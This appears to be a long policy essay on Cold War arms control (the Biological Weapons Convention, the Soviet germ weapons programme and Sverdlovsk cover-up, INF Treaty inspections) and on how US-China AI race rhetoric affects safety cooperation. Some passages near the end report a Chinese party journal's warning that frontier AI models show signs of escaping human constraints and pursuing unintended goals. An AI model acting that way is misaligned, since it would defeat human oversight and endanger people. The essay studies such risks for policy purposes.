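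The negotiators did weaken the text in other ways. In *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, Sims (2001) lists provisions they dropped during their private talks, including limits on research and a role for the UN Secretary-General in investigating alleged breaches. He argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted almost any convention finished quickly, to clear the way for SALT I. Complaints would go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself. Sweden led a failed attempt to keep the veto out of the fact-finding stage. A British minister called the result "the best available compromise in the circumstances" (Hansard, 1971). France abstained in the General Assembly, partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

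The two governments' wish for better relations therefore led to a weaker convention in 1971. They probably would not have agreed on inspections even if they had been more hostile, since neither wanted them.

### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, as diplomats were finishing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme, according to Leitenberg. The programme dated from 1928 and had relied on organisms found in nature. The new work would use genetic engineering to make these organisms deadlier or harder to treat. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise, ran much of this work and answered to the Soviet military.

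Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the Soviet programme, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. About 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff took part, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

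The Russian government still keeps the documents on the purpose of the Soviet biological weapons programme secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs that purpose from interviews with scientists who had heard about military plans second-hand. They described weapons for spreading disease among the survivors of a nuclear war, attacking NATO bases behind the front, or offsetting China's far larger population. Leitenberg points out that the bombers meant to deliver these weapons could not reach the United States beyond Alaska, so the likelier targets were Europe and China, which was also a communist state.

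Soviet scientists had their own reasons for promoting biological weapons. The state had suppressed genetics for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with the West. He supposedly said that party leaders would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not certain that the remark is genuine, but most of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had won over the leadership.

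Brezhnev also had a political reason. In 1971 he reportedly reassured critics of détente in the Politburo that "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while." He reportedly said that large military programmes would continue, and that the Soviet Union could return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. If this account is accurate, détente with the West and his support for new weapons were part of the same plan.

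### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings where they heard that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Some thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American germ warfare buildings that the government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

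The Americans had encouraged Soviet suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon ended the offensive programme, they had a double agent report that it was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

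The deception's effect is uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the programme that the false reports may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about 1971. Both statements could be true if the deception affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not its decision to violate the convention.

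Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had enough information to know that the American programme had ended. But military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to win funding, and the officials who received its reports could not check them. The belief that the programme had continued was probably sincere among some officials and convenient for others. Inspections might have weakened this belief, which matters because a government that expects its rival to cheat has less reason to comply. But the inspections would have had to go further than Petrovsky's tour, because Soviet officials could always suppose that the work had moved to a university or a private company.

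### The Sverdlovsk release

In early April 1979, maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machinery then ran for several hours and released anthrax spores into the air, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. At least 68 people died. Two weeks after the first patients reached hospital, a district health office printed 20,000 leaflets that warned residents about infected animals and uninspected meat. Soviet authorities were misleading residents about the cause before any foreign government had asked about the outbreak.

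Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace how the news got out. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident in October 1979. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

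In March 1980 the American embassy asked for an explanation. Within days the Soviet government answered that people had eaten meat from infected animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. By then, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, leaks from the White House had already turned the question into a public accusation.

The convention obliges its parties to consult each other about problems but not to offer proof, and Soviet officials maintained that their answer met this duty. That same month a conference of the parties had agreed that any party could call a meeting of experts from all member states. Sims thinks the United States should have done so in 1981, after Moscow answered its third approach with the same story. A meeting would not have forced the Soviet government to open Compound 19, but Soviet officials would have had to defend their account before specialists.

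### How scientific exchanges spread the false account

In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on germ weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical, partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak had noticed nothing unusual. In 1986 he asked to meet Soviet doctors, and the secretary-general of Pugwash helped arrange it. Three Soviet medical officials toured the United States in April 1988 and spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists.

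They described 64 deaths among 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. They blamed a batch of contaminated bone meal that farmers had fed to their animals, and said a ceramics factory where many victims worked had sold infected meat on 8 April. They also showed autopsy photographs of diseased intestines. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the account "plausible and consistent with what is known" from earlier outbreaks. A year later he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

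Much of the account was true, which made it persuasive. Livestock had died of anthrax, and workers at the factory had fallen ill. But the officials gave a false explanation of how the workers had caught the disease, and their American listeners had no independent data to test it against.

Einsel (1988) dismissed the exchange as propaganda in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum for the CIA's deputy director. He thought the Soviet government had hurried the 1986 invitation to coincide with a conference reviewing the BWC. He noticed that two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. The Soviet doctors said that families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest work and that children ate at school. Einsel wrote that such figures fitted a workplace accident better. The whole country normally had about 17 intestinal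 cases a year, so the doctors were reporting more than four years' worth from one city in six weeks.

### How the truth came out

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. That December Soviet officials decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a natural cause, according to documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials, and the ministry backed down the next day.

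The American and British ambassadors protested in May, and in August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg finds that Gorbachev knew of the programme and repeatedly denied it too. By then he and President George H. W. Bush were negotiating the end of the Cold War, but better relations had not persuaded the Soviet government to admit the truth.

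In February 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin told Bush that the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk had come from an accident at a germ warfare facility. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief there at the time. He repeated the admission publicly in May.

Meselson then led a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. They interviewed people about the victims, read lists and autopsy records, and mapped where each victim had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. Tissue from between the victims' lungs showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. Research from the 1950s showed that inhaled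 spores can take weeks to cause illness, so a single release could explain deaths spread over nearly two months.

### Hawks, doves and the evidence

American hawks, who wanted a tougher policy towards the Soviet Union, took Sverdlovsk as proof that a communist government would sign treaties and break them. Doves, who hoped for more cooperation, suspected the Reagan administration of using weak evidence to discredit arms control. The doves wanted both countries to open their biological defence laboratories to foreign scientists.

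The hawks were right that the Soviet Union was violating the convention, and they underestimated the programme. But a Pentagon pamphlet attached to Einsel's memorandum repeated reports of 1,000 or more cases, far above the later count. The Reagan administration also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators, including Meselson, found unsubstantiated. Scientists outside the government could not see most of the secret evidence, so the failure of the yellow rain charge gave them a reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was violating the convention.

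Meselson was wrong about the meat, but he had also called for the Soviet Union to open the Sverdlovsk facility and for further study of the victims. Access to evidence in the city eventually settled the question and changed his mind.

Brezhnev's reported remark supports the view that an ideological rival will treat friendly agreements as temporary. But the Soviet government generally kept to the naval rules, which American crews could check, and in 1987 it accepted on-site inspection of missiles while still hiding its biological weapons laboratories. The deception continued after communism ended. In September 1992 Russia promised to let British and American visitors into its military biological laboratories, but the three main ones remained closed, and Russian officials later went back to denying that an offensive programme had existed. The evidence supports distrusting any rival's word on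 matters outsiders can't check, whether or not the rival is communist and however friendly its leaders sound.

### What would make it harder to lie

To report honestly on Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union would have had to admit that it was breaking the treaty. An incident-sharing arrangement could reduce this problem by letting a government report the danger without describing the project behind it. In 1979 that would have meant naming the disease, place and date, and saying that the disease had spread through the air. Other governments could promise not to punish a prompt report. But a government hiding forbidden work might still stay silent, so the arrangement should not depend on honest reporting.

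The government receiving a report needs the right to choose what evidence it sees. The Soviet visitors of 1988 brought totals and selected photographs, but the later investigators needed victims' addresses, workplaces and tissue samples. They also had to work without most of the hospital files, which the KGB had reportedly destroyed. Access within days would leave less time to destroy records. For an AI incident, the closest equivalent might be the original computer logs, with copies sealed in advance so that nobody could rewrite them undetected.

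The accused state must not be able to veto an inquiry, as the Soviet Union could in the Security Council. The people who run the dangerous facility should also answer questions directly, because a hotline between heads of government is of little use if one of them has been misinformed. Yeltsin said that officials had tried to keep the truth from him even after he became president.

A government that alleges a hidden accident should also be obliged to show independent experts enough of its evidence for them to judge it, even if it must protect some sources. American officials had satellite images and intercepted signals that pointed towards Compound 19, but the scientists they most needed to convince heard far more detail from the Soviet side.

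## The INF Treaty: on-site inspection after the "evil empire"

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it was the first arms control treaty between the two countries with intrusive verification. The Soviet government let American officers count the missiles at its bases and live outside one of its missile factories, even though it was still hiding its germ weapons laboratories. Nixon had played down ideology when he negotiated with Moscow, while Reagan had made it central. If ideological language prevents safety agreements, Reagan should have been less likely than Nixon to get inspectors into the Soviet Union.

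### From Orlando to Washington

The dispute began in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In late 1979 NATO offered negotiations and decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe from December 1983. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option," under which he would cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. Soviet negotiators rejected it. They opposed any American deployment and wanted British and French nuclear forces to count towards the Western total.

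On 8 March 1983 Reagan told a meeting of evangelical Christians in Orlando, Florida, that Soviet leaders were "the focus of evil in the modern world." In the same speech, known as the "Evil Empire" speech, he said that Americans should still seek an understanding with those leaders and repeated his offer to eliminate the missiles. His immediate aim was to dissuade American clergy from supporting a freeze on nuclear weapons, according to the Center for History and New Media, which adds that the phrase "evil empire" overshadowed his milder statements of the time.

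Relations worsened that autumn. Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner on 31 August, and Soviet propaganda warned that war might break out if the American missiles arrived. In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its commanders practised the release of nuclear weapons. History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified* reports that the president's intelligence advisory board later concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger."

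Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* cites records indicating that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a surprise nuclear attack. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly and that the Soviet intelligence project meant to detect preparations for an attack was far from ready. On 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks.

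Reagan spoke differently on 16 January 1984. He stressed the common interest in avoiding war, and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and talking about their children. But he did not withdraw what he had said about the Soviet system, and he accused Moscow of violating agreements and mistreating prisoners of conscience. He said that neither side liked the other's system, but that this was "no reason to refuse to talk" (Reagan Library, 1984).

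The war scare may have contributed to this change, but the dates limit how much it could have done so. American officials discussed the need for such a speech on 19 November 1983, and a White House staff member began drafting it that month. Reagan called the intelligence on Soviet alarm "really scary" only in June 1984, although the National Security Archive finds that he was already concerned about Soviet fears months earlier. In his diary he gave a more tactical reason for the speech, which was to counter Soviet claims that he did not sincerely want peace or arms reductions. According to the State Department, the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the speech as propaganda. The two sides held no talks on these missiles in 1984.

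In January 1985 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed to resume negotiations. The talks reopened in March, the month Gorbachev took power. The Soviet government had therefore decided to return to the talks before he became leader, while the United States was still deploying the missiles that had prompted the Soviet walkout. According to the dates given by FAS, the Soviet negotiating position changed only under Gorbachev.

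| Date | Soviet position |
|---|---|
| 1981–1983 | No new American missiles; British and French forces count |
| January 1986 | Remove American and Soviet missiles from Europe, within a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| October 1986, Reykjavik | Keep 100 warheads each, none in Europe; accept intrusive inspection in principle |
| February 1987 | Sign a separate treaty on these missiles |
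| July 1987 | Eliminate them worldwide, along with shorter-range missiles |

The Reykjavik summit ended without a general agreement because the two leaders disagreed about Reagan's plan for missile defence. The offer of February 1987 mattered because the missile treaty no longer had to wait for a settlement on space weapons. The terms of July 1987 went further than Reagan's original proposal.

### How the inspections worked

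Each side needed a declaration from the other before it could inspect. Each government listed all its missiles, launchers and related equipment as of 1 November 1987, said where they were, and promised to update the list every six months. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty Text* (1987), missiles could be only at the listed sites or in transit between them for no more than 25 days, so a single missile found anywhere else would have been a violation.

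In July and August 1988 each side checked the other's list in "baseline" inspections. American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe. The two countries had the right to more than 340 inspections in the first year, including later visits (Harahan 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history). In 1987 the United States had carried out only one inspection on Soviet-bloc territory, under a European agreement on observing military exercises.

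The host country knew that a team was coming but not where it would go. For a baseline inspection, the team leader named the site between 4 and 48 hours after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours at the site, and the hosts could agree to eight more. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

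The rules also protected secrets. Inspectors could measure a missile but could examine it only from the outside. If they wanted a photograph, their hosts took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. An official from each country signed the measurements. Under the protocol published by FAS, if the hosts could not resolve a question during the visit, the inspectors recorded it in their report, with copies of any photographs.

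After the baseline visits, each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Other teams watched the missiles being burned, crushed, cut up or blown up. The Soviet Union also destroyed 72 by launching them. By May 1991 the United States had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

The factories posed a harder problem. The plant at Votkinsk, in a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. So the two governments agreed that up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant and check what came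 out, without going in. They weighed and measured railcars, and could X-ray the stages inside to measure them. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that they could also have a canister opened eight times a year, so a factory manager who hid an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister would risk discovery. Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

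These arrangements reduced the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A state could learn a lot about a rival's missile base, but that knowledge was of little use if the base was about to lose its missiles. At Votkinsk, which was still producing weapons, the inspectors stayed outside. The treaty also gave them no right to search undeclared sites. Both governments relied on satellites to find missiles hidden there, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

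Inspection still caused quarrels. On 1 March 1990 a railcar left Votkinsk with a missile, and Soviet officials refused to send it through the new X-ray machine because they did not accept that the machine was ready for use. The Americans kept the railcar under observation. On 9 March the Soviets took it away, and two more followed without a scan. By then the American commander had used his right to have the first canister opened. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures. By the end of March the machine was scanning railcars, according to FAS. Relations between the two governments were far better than in 1983, but the Americans could check the first missile while diplomats argued about the machine because the treaty gave them detailed inspection rights.

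### Why Moscow agreed

In *Political Worldviews in International Relations*, Haas and Henry Nau give Reagan's confrontational policy much of the credit. They argue that he revived American military and economic strength while insisting that the two systems were not morally equivalent, and that this forced the Soviet Union to take negotiations seriously because it could not compete outside them. The order of events gives their argument some support, since the Soviet government accepted terms close to Reagan's 1981 proposal after the American missiles had arrived. Reagan also believed that candour had helped. In 1988 he recalled that his administration had "said communism was bad" and that the differences between the countries went deeper than counts of warheads.

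This evidence is more about the effect of weapons than of rhetoric. NATO had decided to deploy the missiles in 1979, before Reagan took office, and a president with milder rhetoric could have deployed them too. Ideological language may have helped indirectly by winning voters' support for higher military spending. But Moscow first responded to the deployment by leaving the talks. According to the Gorbachev Foundation's *Reagan, Bush, and Gorbachev*, the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argues that Western pressure prolonged the Cold War, while the writer Peter Schweizer credits it with the Soviet collapse.

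Others stress Reagan's shift towards diplomacy. According to Maddux, the journalist Don Oberdorfer dates this shift to 1983, before Gorbachev took power. The Soviet return to the talks in 1985 fits this view. However, the Soviet government publicly rejected Reagan's January 1984 speech, and a year passed before it agreed to talk. Gromyko also had a reason to return whatever Reagan's tone, because staying away had failed to stop the American missiles. The milder language may have made it easier for him to return, but there is little sign that it changed what Moscow would accept.

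Soviet economic strain is a better explanation of why Gorbachev wanted a deal. He told the Politburo in October 1986 that the threat would grow if they failed to prevent another round of the arms race, "because we are already at the limits of our capabilities." According to figures that Haas and Nau cite, military spending rose from 13.5 per cent of Soviet output in 1976 to 18 per cent in 1988. But strain does not explain why he accepted inspectors, because a government short of money could also have cut its forces without a treaty, or offered a treaty that satellites could verify, as Brezhnev had done.

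Gorbachev's beliefs help explain why the Soviet Union began to accept on-site inspection, which American governments had been requesting for more than 30 years. Khrushchev and Brezhnev had treated peaceful coexistence as a form of class struggle, but the party programme adopted in early 1986 no longer described it that way. The change was part of what Gorbachev called "new thinking," which held that countries with different systems shared an interest in survival and could not make themselves safe at each other's expense. A leader who believed this had less reason to regard every foreign inspector as an enemy agent. In 1986 his government admitted the American seismologists near Semipalatinsk, accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe and agreed in principle to inspections of missiles.

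The wish for agreements may also have partly produced the new doctrine. Gorbachev had suspended nuclear tests in August 1985, months before the party changed its programme. New thinking also did not make his government open about everything, since he continued to deny that the germ weapons programme existed. Most plausibly, the American missiles and the cost of the arms race gave him reasons to want this treaty, and his beliefs made him willing to accept inspections.

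The missiles also explain why Gorbachev accepted such unequal reductions. The Soviet Union gave up 1,000 more missiles than the United States, which a government concerned with relative gains might have refused to do. But in exchange for SS-20s that were aimed at America's allies and could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, Gorbachev got rid of American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet territory.

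The INF Treaty is therefore a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Reagan signed nothing comparable in his first term, when his language was harshest, and by 1987 he and Gorbachev had both softened their language. The treaty does show that a leader can call a rival's system evil and still make a demanding agreement with it four years later. But the Soviet side had long resisted inspection, so a change in how Soviet leaders saw the contest probably mattered more than anything Reagan said about it.

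### Limiting a danger and ending a rivalry

The two governments signed the treaty while they were still rivals. On the eve of the Washington summit, Shultz said that nothing in Gorbachev's new thinking suggested that "the end of the adversarial struggle" was near. In January 1988, a month after the signing, Reagan's *National Security Strategy* described the long-term Soviet threat as not perceptibly smaller. Shultz said in February that he found it hard to believe relations with Moscow would ever be normal.

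American leaders changed their minds that spring. In April Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, a legislature with real power, independent courts and protection for free speech. A party conference approved the proposals in June. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought they described "something closer to European social democracy" than Soviet socialism. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, recalled realising he would have to think about a world without a Cold War. In Moscow at the start of June, a journalist asked Reagan whether he could declare the Cold War over, and he answered, "I think right now, of course."

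Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, examined what persuaded American leaders that the Cold War was ending. He compared the timing of their statements with changes in Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics, and found that their belief followed the domestic reforms most closely. As his theory predicts, they saw less of a threat as the ideological distance narrowed.

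The dates are not decisive. Until the Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988, the administration had a reason to sound wary in public, because senators might have rejected a treaty from officials who seemed to trust Moscow. Reagan also wrote in his memoirs that his meetings with Gorbachev in Moscow had built trust. But he had met Gorbachev earlier, at Geneva and Reykjavik, without concluding that the Cold War was ending, which suggests that the reforms mattered.

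Limiting a danger therefore requires different beliefs from ending a rivalry. To accept the INF Treaty, American leaders had to believe that the Soviet Union would comply or that they would catch it cheating. To regard the rivalry as over, they had to believe that the Soviet government no longer wanted the things that had made it an enemy. Inspectors could help with the first belief by counting missiles, but they could not examine a government's aims. Shultz expected the Soviet Union to remain an adversary, which gave him a reason to want inspectors there. Ideological distance is a smaller obstacle to limiting one danger than to ending a rivalry, provided that each side can check what the other does.

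### The end of the treaty

The treaty outlived the Soviet Union, but the right to short-notice inspections expired on 31 May 2001, along with the Americans' right to watch the gates at Votkinsk. The ban remained in force. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was too short for the treaty to cover. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which is hard to establish from the outside. In December 2018 Russia refused to let Americans inspect the missile, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018).

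In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations as a key reason. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Communist rule in Russia had ended more than 25 years earlier. The two governments were disputing a fact about one missile, and neither still had the right to send inspectors to check it.

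## How the AI rivalry is described, and whether the description moves opinion

Most of the Cold War language that affected arms control came from presidents, party leaders and senators. Politicians and company executives both describe the AI rivalry, and the executives often do so in testimony and letters to the governments that regulate them. Both groups mix ideological and positional language, sometimes in the same sentence.

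### Democracy and dominance

President Joe Biden described the wider contest with China in ideological terms, calling it a contest between democracies and autocracies at a press conference in March 2021 and saying that democracies had to prove their system worked. On AI, he could sound much like his successor. In his farewell address in January 2025 he said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it, though he also warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). His officials were reportedly blunter in private. Axios reporters quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recalled that Biden's senior team worried about ethics, misinformation and job losses but judged every move by whether it kept China from "beating us to the AI punch."

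Executives have used more openly ideological language about AI itself, and Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives many examples. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would develop powerful AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. Authoritarian governments would then have to choose between sharing in the benefits on the group's terms and facing a stronger military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, wrote that year that "the free world's very survival is at stake." In 2025 OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, told the Trump administration that the right policies would let AI "built on democratic principles" prevail over the "autocratic, authoritarian" AI of the Chinese Communist Party. Its submission mentioned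 China more than 30 times.

The Trump administration has talked mostly about which country leads in AI. The first line of its July 2025 AI Action Plan describes an AI race for "global dominance." David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." In spring 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." By that reasoning a British or Japanese standard would also be a threat, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the other country is a democracy.

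### Shared benefit and shared danger

Chinese leaders publicly describe AI as a common good. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should become a source of common prosperity and common security, and asked countries to build a fair system of global governance together.

Four months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, used much stronger language about danger. Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published on 16 November, warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion," AI might develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the passage on 27 November, so its editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

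Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But jacquesthibs cautioned that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase more loosely, as "intelligence burst."

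The essay's author also criticized the United States, complaining that "certain countries" had imposed round after round of export controls, formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations and tried to export a single set of values. The author argued that this had worn down trust between the major powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. The author was calmer about differences in values, writing that Americans and Europeans start from individual rights while developing countries weigh individual against public interests, so they draw ethical red lines in different places. To address these differences, the author proposed long-term dialogue and rules that work alongside each other.

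Talk of shared benefit can also raise China's standing, because a government that speaks for the countries left out of AI gains influence over the rules. The author cited World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of venture investment in AI, and presented the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026, as China's response to the exclusion of other countries.

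The essay's practical advice is also milder than its warning. It recommends that governments build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on those would reveal little about whether a frontier model was escaping human control.

### Would the two systems use AI differently?

People who describe the rivalry as ideological have a serious reason to care who wins. They think the two political systems would use very powerful AI differently. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. If AI can do much of their work, rulers will face fewer refusals. Elections, independent courts and a free press would still limit a democratic government, but a one-party state lacks those limits, and its leaders could use AI to make their rule permanent or impose it on others.

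If that is right, an agreement that restrains both sides equally is not neutral. A negotiator might think parity between the United States and China is fair, while someone who holds the ideological view would see it as a danger in itself. That person could still accept a channel for communicating about incidents, since it wouldn't limit either country's capabilities.

The argument is weakest when the danger is loss of control, because it matters much less which government built a model if no government can control it. So the disagreement depends partly on whether the nearer danger seems to be a hostile state that controls its AI or AI that nobody controls. The argument also relies on the limits on democratic governments holding, and AI could weaken those too.

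### The criticism of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has called the story of a US-Chinese race for global dominance largely "a fiction," because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of it. He argues that the real race is between American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

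Chinese policy provided some evidence for his view. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The government had made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, a prominent Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

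By November 2026, leaders of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself, according to jacquesthibs, and Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training." A party journal was warning of an intelligence explosion. This doesn't prove that the Chinese government is racing, but it is harder than it was in 2025 to argue that only Americans think in these terms.

Critics had worried that talk of an AI race would be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China might feel compelled to race if the idea took hold. The change in Chinese talk cannot confirm that warning, because Chinese developers may instead have noticed how quickly their own models were improving.

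*Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the most detailed account of how describing AI development as a race could obstruct safety agreements. Xiao argues that a race makes speed the priority, so developers reveal less and sharing information becomes politically sensitive. Officials who think every gain for one side is a loss for the other also tend to read precautions as hostile moves. That is especially dangerous with AI, because a malfunction can look like a deliberate attack and officials may have little time to find out which it was. Xiao proposes managing shared risks separately from competition over capabilities, starting with exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises on system failures and ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear.

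Xiao's argument is mainly against positional language, which presents AI as a race for rank. The harms Xiao lists could all occur without anyone mentioning communism or democracy. If American politicians stopped talking about autocracy but kept talking about dominance, most of this criticism would still apply.

There is some direct evidence that the word "dominance" does harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. Transformer reports that at a meeting there a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark, reported second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible, because a Chinese official who proposes limits on Chinese AI has to explain why the country should accept them while its rival openly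 tries to dominate.

Talk of dominance also creates a difficulty that talk of democracy does not, because two governments can disapprove of each other's systems indefinitely, as the American and Soviet governments did, but they cannot both dominate. In the earlier worked example, a frame that makes a government mind its rival's gains can make cooperation fail even with verification. But such language did not prevent the incident channel of September 2026, which does not require either side to give up its position.

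### Who gains from the story

Transformer accuses companies of using the race with China to avoid regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors with different rules. In 2024 a campaign website financed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring companies to test the safety of powerful models before release would "let China take the lead on AI." According to a New Yorker report, Altman also used the race to seek money, telling American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

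The companies' best reply is the one they have given lawmakers, that rules binding only American firms help Chinese ones. They also say they don't oppose all rules. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down," according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. His audience was receptive. At the same hearing Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said that "we want to win against China."

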